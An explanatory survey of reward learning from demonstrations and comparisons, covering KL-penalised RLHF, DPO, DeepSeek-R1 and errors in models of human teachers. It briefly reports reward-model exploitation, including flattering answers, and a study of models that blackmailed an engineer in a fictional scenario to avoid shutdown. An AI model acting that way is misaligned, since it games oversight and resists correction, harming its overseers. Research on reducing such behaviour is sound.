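Most of the judges in the tests had also produced the training data. A separate group of contractors who had produced none of it preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of its teachers. But all the contractors had to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method trains the model toward the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly the contractors and researchers.

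### The penalised objective

In InstructGPT's third step, the reward model scored new answers without a person checking each one. It had learned mostly from comparisons of earlier models' answers. This resembles the test in which Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model and Atari agents learned to exploit its mistakes. A language model can find answers that the reward model scores too highly, including ones that only flatter the reader. The penalty makes this less likely by discouraging answers that the fine-tuned model would rarely give.

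Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ the fine-tuned model. For each prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$. It is 0 when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from $\pi_0$.

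The best policy has a simple formula. Both expectations are over the same answers, so they can be combined:

$$J(\pi) = -\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}\right]$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Let $Z(x)$ be its total, and divide by it to get a distribution:

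$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \ln Z(x) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The new probability of each answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the basic argument for variational inference, a standard way of approximating probability distributions.

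For example, suppose a fine-tuned model has three ways to answer a question about how long to steep black tea:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New, $\lambda = 1$ | New, $\lambda = 0.5$ | New, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a time | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| Gives a time and a reason | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% | 0.01% |
| Also explains how to adjust the strength | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% | 99.99% |

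As the penalty gets lighter, the model goes from giving all three answers fairly often to nearly always giving the one with the highest reward. An answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward is.

### Demonstrations as a prior

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the original model as the prior and $e^{r/\lambda}$ as the evidence. In InstructGPT, the original model is the one fine-tuned on demonstrations, so both the demonstrations and the pretraining text shape the prior, and the assessments supply the evidence.

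On this view, the penalty matters even if the reward model is perfect and the learner has tried every possible answer. Without it, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarisation and other tasks, where maximising reward made text less fluent and more repetitive. A single best answer might be enough for some prompts, but keeping several can also let the model's outputs reflect its uncertainty.

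The penalised objective uses Bayes' rule to give probabilities to answers, whereas Jeon and colleagues' product rule gives probabilities to possible goals. The penalised objective therefore carries over how often the demonstrators did something without modelling why they did it.

The difference matters when demonstrators have habits. Suppose the contractors start 99% of their answers with a heading, and the fine-tuned model copies them. If the reward model scores answers equally with and without a heading, the trained model will still use one 99% of the time. If answers without a heading score higher by 1, then with $\lambda = 1$ the model will use a heading 97% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it will use one less than 1% of the time.

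The penalty weight therefore determines how much the assessments count relative to the demonstrations, and somebody has to choose it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such choices. It also doesn't yet explain some regularities in training, such as average reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

The penalty may not be essential in practice, either. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. At the same distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but doesn't improve the answers by the true standard.

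### Matching the demonstration's score

Demonstrations can also limit over-optimisation by showing how high a good answer should score. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward model both the learner's answer $y$ and a demonstration $y_D$ for the same prompt. The learner then maximises

$$-\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y_D)\right)^2$$

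If the demonstration scores 4, an answer that scores 4 is ideal. Answers that score 3 and 5 are equally bad, so the learner gains nothing by pushing the score as high as possible.

In one test, the learner had to continue positive film reviews. Maximising the reward without a penalty produced nearly perfect scores but very unnatural text. A penalty weight of 0.1 gave the most successful and natural reviews, while 0.3 matched the scores of human reviews most closely. The researchers had to train a model with each value to find this out. Matching the demonstrations' scores avoided this search and produced more successful reviews than fine-tuning on the demonstrations, with about the same naturalness.

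The second test was summarising posts from the website Reddit. At first, the learner matched the demonstrations' scores from the reward model but wrote summaries of about 138 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 40 in the demonstrations. Rita and colleagues then had it match the length too. Another language model judged the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Summaries | Average tokens | Success | Factuality | Naturalness |
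|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 40 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 44 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Maximising reward with a tuned length penalty | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Matching demonstrations' scores and lengths | 39 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The learner gained much more from the demonstrations by matching their scores than by copying their words. But ordinary reinforcement learning did almost as well once the researchers tuned it, so the main advantage of matching scores is that it needs less tuning.

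The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it discourages the learner from improving on its teacher. An answer can match the demonstration's score for the wrong reasons. For instance, if the reward model scores confident language too highly, a confident but mistaken answer could get the target score.

### Learning the reward from both channels

In the standard sequence, the reward model learns only from comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes what the demonstrations reveal about people's preferences. Their method trains the reward model on both. Like LEOPARD, it puts all the evidence into one objective, and it repeats these steps:

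1. The language model improves its answers according to the current reward model.
2. The learner takes a demonstration and one of its own answers, and adjusts the reward model to raise the demonstration's score relative to its own.
3. In the same update, it adjusts the reward model to fit the human comparisons.

If $R_\theta$ is the reward model, $y_D$ a demonstration and $y_\pi$ an answer from the current policy, the demonstrations change the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

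$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y_D)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y_\pi)\right]$$

When the learner's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, the two terms cancel and this pressure stops. LEOPARD keeps ranking the demonstrations above the learner's attempts even then.

Li and colleagues use a simple case to explain why joint fitting could work better than the standard sequence. In the standard sequence, the final policy depends on the sum of two rewards, one implied by the demonstrations and one learned from the comparisons. This follows from the formula for $\pi^*$, because multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms. The sum does not weight each reward by the amount of data behind it. With joint fitting, each source has more influence when it provides more data.

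Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. A appears in 90 of 100 demonstrations, but B wins four out of five comparisons. With $\lambda = 1$, the standard sequence gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

The joint method pools the data and gives

$$\frac{90 + 1}{100 + 5} \approx 0.87$$

If there were 5,000 comparisons instead and B still won 80% of them, the standard sequence would again give 0.69. The joint method would give 0.21, because the comparisons would now greatly outnumber the demonstrations.

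Pooling demonstrations and comparisons makes sense if they are equally good evidence of what people want. If the demonstrators chose an option out of habit, 100 demonstrations of it could outweigh five careful comparisons that favor another. The designer can change the weight of the demonstrations, but then has to know how far to trust them.

In experiments with language models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the joint method scored higher than the standard sequence at several ratios of demonstrations to comparisons. It also scored higher on average across six benchmarks with a model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. In the tests with smaller models, however, the demonstrations were 10,000 preferred answers taken from a set of comparisons. Language models had written these answers, and they had already been judged better than alternatives,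 so they may have fitted the comparisons better than independent human demonstrations would.

### Why use a reward model at all?

A designer can also leave out the reward model. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two answers. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry model gives

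$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The learner can fit its policy directly to the comparisons with this formula. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023. It is simpler than the standard sequence because the model doesn't have to write and score new answers during training.

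The longer route still tends to give better results. This is puzzling because a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons, and the answers the language model writes during reinforcement learning contain no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain the difference in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same set of reward functions as the policy.

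They then compared the two routes on summarising Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm (DPO) for both. In the longer route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new comparison for training the language model. The longer route's summaries won more often when judged by GPT-4o, another language model. The longer route also improved a model that had already finished training directly on the same human comparisons.

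Swamy and colleagues tested several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The longer route stays closer to the original model | Use the same penalty for both routes | The difference remained |
| Extra examples make the search for a good policy easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts for the model to practise on | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use comparisons of answers from a single model | The longer route still helped |
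| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Test them on familiar and unfamiliar answers | They did better on both |

The last result supports the explanation but does not show why reward models do better, even though they started from the same network and learned from the same data as the policies.

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging an answer is often simpler than writing a good one. In a maze, for example, a learner can recognise a successful route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find such a route from any starting point it has to know the right direction in every cell. A learner can therefore pick up a simple reward function from fewer comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that follows from it. Learning the reward function first adds no information, but it narrows the search to policies that are good according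 to some simple standard.

If this is right, a much smaller model should judge summaries nearly as well as a large one, and Swamy and colleagues found that it did. The advantage of the longer route should also disappear when writing is as easy as judging. When they tested this with two-word summaries, the advantage fell to about one percentage point at most.

In another test, the reward was the overlap between the model's summary and a specific human-written summary. The longer route through a reward model again gave no advantage. To judge the overlap accurately, the reward model would need enough information to reproduce the human summary itself.

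The two-word test supports their explanation, although very short summaries may also leave little room for improvement. The overlap test is weaker evidence, because a reward model that isn't given the human summary will score inaccurately, and inaccurate scores wouldn't help under any of the other explanations either.

Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited data. In their experiments, it stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they increased the number of comparisons, so they probably had far too little data for it to vanish. Their argument also applies to demonstrations, because a learner can first fit a reward model to them. Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same idea, that a reward function can describe a task more simply than the policy does.

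### DeepSeek-R1 with and without example answers

Mathematics and programming are good tests of this idea because a computer can often check an answer that is hard to find. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from the same pretrained model using such checks. R1-Zero learned only from assessments, while R1 also learned from example answers.

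For R1-Zero, the assessor was a set of automatic rules. They checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer's advantage was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose, leaving aside format, that two of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The correct answers have an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing from that reward.

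R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a question will get at least one of 16 attempts right about 93% of the time, but a model with a one in 10,000 chance will do so on only about one question in 600. R1-Zero could do without demonstrations because pretraining had already made correct answers fairly common. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

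The checks did not measure everything that people care about. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the researchers therefore alternated between examples and assessments:

1. The pretrained model learned from a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It practised on questions with automatic checks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
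3. It learned from a larger set of examples, about 800,000 according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which has since been updated. Many of these were the model's own answers, chosen for their quality.
4. It practised again with automatic checks and, near the end, with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table shows scores after each step. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions. AlpacaEval uses an automatic judge to compare the model's answers to general requests with those of another model.

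| Test | R1-Zero | R1, step 1 | R1, step 2 | R1, step 3 | R1, step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The best comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after step 2, because by then both had practised with automatic checks. R1, which had also seen examples, was much better at following instructions but somewhat worse at mathematics. The automatic checks in step 2 greatly improved R1's mathematics but barely changed its instruction-following score, so the examples had apparently taught it things the checks didn't measure.

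Guo and colleagues argue that human examples can hold a model back, because people often leave out the steps where they reflect on and check their reasoning. The lower mathematics scores are consistent with this, but the two models may not have had the same amount of practice, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the examples. The final R1 was slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME and still clearly worse on the CNMO, a Chinese contest.

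Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval after step 1 came in step 4, the only step that used preference-based rewards. Guo and colleagues used these rewards for only the last 400 of step 4's 1,700 training steps, because longer training could lead the model to exploit the reward model. They did not have this concern about the automatic checks, which are harder to exploit. The preferences came from DeepSeek's earlier model V3, which judged 66,000 pairs of answers. Automatic judges in tests such as AlpacaEval may favour similar answers, so part of the improvement may not reflect what people would prefer.

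### Principles and examples at Anthropic

By 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an important third source of evidence in its constitution, a written account of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays "a crucial role" in training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the later stages of training aim at behaviour in line with those values, and paid workers help by choosing between answers and testing the model's safety. The card's description of the training process doesn't give the amount of each kind of data.

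*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on documents about the constitution, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning in many different situations. The researchers wanted to fix a failure in which earlier models acted unethically to reach a goal. In one fictional scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

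The researchers began with about 10,000 examples in which an AI model faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. These lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the model in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The result was similar when both versions had the same number of examples, so the improvement seems to come from the explanations.

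The reasons may help because they make an action less ambiguous. A refusal to blackmail an engineer could come from a rule against blackmail, a fear of getting caught or a general respect for people's decisions. These motives lead to different behaviour in other situations, and the action alone doesn't show which one the learner should adopt.

The researchers got the same improvement from about 3 million tokens of examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The largest set of temptations had 85 million tokens. The advice examples also led to better behaviour in a broader set of tests, even though the model had to act for itself in those tests rather than give advice.

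A Claude model wrote the answers used as demonstrations, then revised each one using the relevant part of the constitution, a set of principles written by people. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the revision, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%.

Even without examples of the tested behaviour, training on texts about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models that started with this training kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that principles and examples work best together. They stress that this training can't replace good rewards in reinforcement learning. Their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

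Kutasov and colleagues also tried replacing the demonstrations in which the model resisted temptation with ones that scored well with the reward model Anthropic used for training on human preferences. This worked even worse. They think the reward model, which was similar to Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

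## What if the learner has a wrong model of its teacher?

Every method so far relies on a model of the teacher, such as the assumption that the owner chooses well apart from occasional slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a bad assumption can go undetected however much data the learner has.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

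Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, so every pair with $p(R) = \pi$ is consistent with the observations.

Suppose the owner always puts milk in the tea. The owner may like milk and plan perfectly. But the same behaviour would come from an owner who hates milk and always picks the worst option by their own standards. To put this generally, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

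$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The owner may also add milk by reflex, without caring about it at all. Any reward function fits $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces $\pi$.

In the earlier example, a second kettle could show whether the owner was saving time or electricity, but only because the robot assumed that the owner acted optimally with both kettles. Without that assumption, no new kitchen can separate $(p, R)$ from $(-p, -R)$, since the two pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the robot knows what the owner would do in every situation, whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that it can't rule out.

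Opposite goals can both be plausible explanations of the same action. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one hand could beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Knowing how she reasoned would settle the question, but an observer sees only the call. Watching her play other hands would help only an observer who already assumes that she is fairly sensible.

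### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. These three useless pairs come close to that limit:

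| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

A few lines of code can build each of them from the policy. A realistic account of a person has to contain much more. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the account would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

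Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless pairs are simple, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex. But even if that conjecture is wrong, simplicity still can't reliably distinguish a realistic pair from its opposite, which differs by two minus signs.

The success of simplicity in physics, where plenty of strange theories also fit the data, doesn't show that it will work here. A physicist can often be satisfied with correct predictions, and all these pairs make the same predictions. The robot also needs the right reward function, because it has to do things that its owner wouldn't or couldn't do.

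### Why asking the owner isn't enough

If the robot asks whether the owner likes milk, pressing "good" in answer is also behaviour, so the owner's policy already includes it. An owner who hates milk and always reports the opposite of what they think would press the same button as one who likes it. It is sensible to assume that people usually mean what they say, but the robot can't infer this from the button presses alone.

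People's judgements of themselves are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people described their values, and in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A learner that relied on such judgements would need to decide which to believe.

In a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano makes a related argument about what he calls the easy goal inference problem. A learner with unlimited computing power has a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations, including how they would answer any question. From this, it has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved.

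A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the learner imitate them. To do better than the person, the learner has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't produce this model by getting better at predicting behaviour, because a prediction can be right whether or not the behaviour was a mistake. Simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

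### Learning the teacher's biases

These arguments rule out learning a person's goal without any assumptions, but weak assumptions might be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could work out its teacher's biases. They describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to a taste for short-term pleasure could conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, when in fact the student underestimated the work.

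The learner assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. It also needs either to know the person's reward function in some tasks or to assume that the person is close to optimal. In the first case, a neural network learns the person's planner from the tasks with known rewards, and the learner then uses this planner to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the second, the network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and the learner then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

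The tests used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent could get by planning with the inferred rewards:

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
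| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row fits the theory, because a learner can't tell a goal from its opposite without assuming the teacher is near-optimal. When the learner did assume this, learning the teacher's biases worked better on average than using a fixed model of the teacher.

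The neural network also planned poorly. When the demonstrator was optimal, the best learned planner in the main comparison got 86.9% of the maximum, while an exact planning method got 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results are more favourable to learning, because the exact method got only 8.7% when an otherwise optimal demonstrator chose with Boltzmann noise, and averaged 71.9% across all 12 demonstrators. The demonstrators were all simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

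A teacher's bias can even help a learner that knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist heads for the larger reward anyway. A learner that knows about the optimism learns more from this mistake than from the rational choice.

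### Options the teacher never had

A learner can correctly model how a person chooses but still misjudge which options they were choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

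Such an error can reverse what the robot learns. Suppose the owner likes weak tea but has forgotten about two pots, which have now steeped for 8 and 10 minutes. They drink the 8-minute tea. The robot considers two goals, one where each extra minute of steeping adds 1 to the reward and one where it subtracts 1. With a rationality coefficient of 1 and no initial preference for either goal, the robot reaches these conclusions:

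| Options the robot thinks the owner had | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 8 and 10 minutes | 7 to 1 that the owner prefers weaker tea |
| 3, 5 and 8 minutes | 160 to 1 that the owner prefers stronger tea |
| 3, 5, 8 and 10 minutes | 20 to 1 that the owner prefers stronger tea |

Freedman and colleagues tested different errors in four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person chose the best demonstration available to them, and the robot made its inference with a wrong choice set. Regret is the reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set:

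| Who has the best option | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets contain it | Too small | 0.04 |
| Both sets contain it | Too large | −0.04 |
| Both sets contain it | Some options missing, others wrongly added | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's set contains it | Too large | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's set contains it | Some options missing, others wrongly added | 2.059 |

The median was 0 in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain if the person would choose the same demonstration from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret in that case is zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

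One case in the last row had a regret of 24.7. Errors of this kind can make the person's choice look like the worst option, as in the second row of the tea table. The robot then learns the opposite of the truth, and in one of the paper's examples it concluded that the person liked lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. This would reduce the damage in the tea example, but the robot would still be wrong. In the peanut example, the robot made its mistake because it assumed too many options. Errors are easiest to catch when the person does something the robot's model rules out, because the robot can then detect that the model is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

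### Misjudging how reliable each channel is

Two results from Ghosal and colleagues support their advice to assume a low value when the rationality coefficient is uncertain. If the teacher never makes a mistake, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever coefficient the learner assumes. But if the teacher makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises.

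For example, suppose two cups differ in value by 1 and the owner accidentally picks the worse one. The robot is deciding between the owner's true preference and the opposite one. This slip favours the wrong preference by 2.7 to 1 if the robot assumes a coefficient of 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 if it assumes a coefficient of 10.

The error can also distort the relative weight the robot gives each channel. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the true coefficient was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, while the default was 1 for both. In a simple choice between two options, this default makes the robot give a demonstration ten times too much weight and a comparison ten times too little. In the simulation, the wrong coefficients caused harm mainly by leading the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In another simulation, where the default was too high for every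 channel, the main problem was that the robot misinterpreted the answers.

Estimating the coefficient from data can partly make up for biases that the model leaves out. It helped when simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense rewards, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. The best coefficient for the optimists and pessimists varied with the reward function, so an estimate from one task didn't carry over well to another. Even where estimation helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

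Assessments can also mislead a learner that knows how reliable they are but not what they mean. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) simulated teachers who trained an agent to reach a goal without entering forbidden rooms. The agent treated each assessment as a judgement of its latest action. This worked when the teacher was judging the latest action. When the teacher was assessing the long-run consequences of the agent's current policy, agents that valued future rewards reached the goal but often entered forbidden rooms, while short-sighted agents mostly avoided those rooms but rarely reached the goal.

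### A person who yields to temptation

Some mistakes are so regular that no number of ordinary choices can reveal a person's real preference. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies people who give in to temptation, using an economic model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Each item $x$ has a commitment utility $c(x)$, which is its value to the person on reflection, and a temptation utility $t(x)$. The person picks the item with the highest $c(x) + t(x)$.

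Suppose the owner can have fruit or a biscuit with their tea. The table gives two different owners:

| | Fruit: $c$ | Fruit: $t$ | Biscuit: $c$ | Biscuit: $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Owner 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For both owners, the totals are 2 for fruit and 3 for the biscuit, so both take the biscuit. But on reflection, Owner 1 wants fruit and Owner 2 wants the biscuit. Milli proves that any set of such choices is consistent with two exactly opposite rankings of the items by commitment utility.

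The robot can do better by asking what should be in the cupboard before the owner gets hungry. The value of a menu $A$ is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\left[c(x) + t(x)\right] - \max_{x \in A} t(x)$$

The last term measures how much having the most tempting item within reach lowers a cupboard's value. For Owner 1, a cupboard with only fruit is worth 2, and one with both items is worth 0. For Owner 2, the same cupboards are worth 0 and 1. A single question about these two cupboards can therefore tell the owners apart.

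With $n$ items there are $2^n - 1$ possible menus, but many are equally good. Ten items give 1,023 menus, which fall into at most 55 groups of equal value. Milli's method ranks all the menus using on the order of $n^2 \log n$ comparisons, and an approximate version needs only on the order of $n \log n$.

This shows that the right kind of assessment can recover preferences that ordinary choices conceal. It doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Milli assumes that people foresee their own temptation and aren't tempted while they answer. An owner who is already hungry when the robot asks about the cupboard may not meet the second condition.

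### Teachers who are still learning

A teacher may also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. An owner who has just bought ten new teas will drink some they dislike before settling on a favourite. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn from such a person without seeing how much they enjoyed each cup.

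They first consider a person who is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, the robot can do nearly as well by copying the person's previous choice. If the person's total loss after $T$ cups is always at most $\sqrt{T}$, the robot's is at most $1 + \sqrt{T}$, which is at most about 0.01 per cup after 10,000 cups.

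If the owner settles on oolong, the robot can't reliably learn the value of the other teas by watching. The owner may find green tea almost as good or undrinkable and, as a no-regret learner, needn't keep trying it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the errors in an observer's reward estimates can keep adding up at a constant rate, however long the observer watches.

The second kind of person Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider is Boltzmann-rational and gradually learns the true rewards. This owner keeps trying all the teas, so the robot can estimate each tea's value from how often the owner picks it. The owner's early experiments distort these frequencies less over time. They prove that this way of estimating rewards works if the coefficient is known and the rewards have a fixed total, but they leave several related guarantees as conjectures.

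A robot therefore needs to know how its owner learns. If the owner is a no-regret learner and never drinks green tea again, the robot can infer only that oolong is at least as good. Under the Boltzmann model, the same behaviour would mean green tea is far worse.

### When agreement misleads

If a demonstration and an assessment indicate the same goal, the robot becomes more confident in that goal. How much more confident depends on whether demonstrations and assessments tend to be wrong at the same time.

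Suppose the robot is equally unsure between two goals, and each channel points to the wrong one 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, both channels are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, the odds are 16 to 1 that they are right. If they share every error, both are right 80% of the time and both are wrong 20%, so the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as for one channel.

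Between these extremes, let $e$ be the error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors. When the channels agree, the odds that they are right are

$$\frac{(1-e)^2 + \rho e(1-e)}{e^2 + \rho e(1-e)}$$

If the channels' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the odds are 6 to 1. The usual product rule treats the channels as independent, so it would still give 16 to 1. The gap widens with more channels. If ten channels agree, the odds are over a million to one when their errors are independent, but still 4 to 1 when the channels share all their errors.

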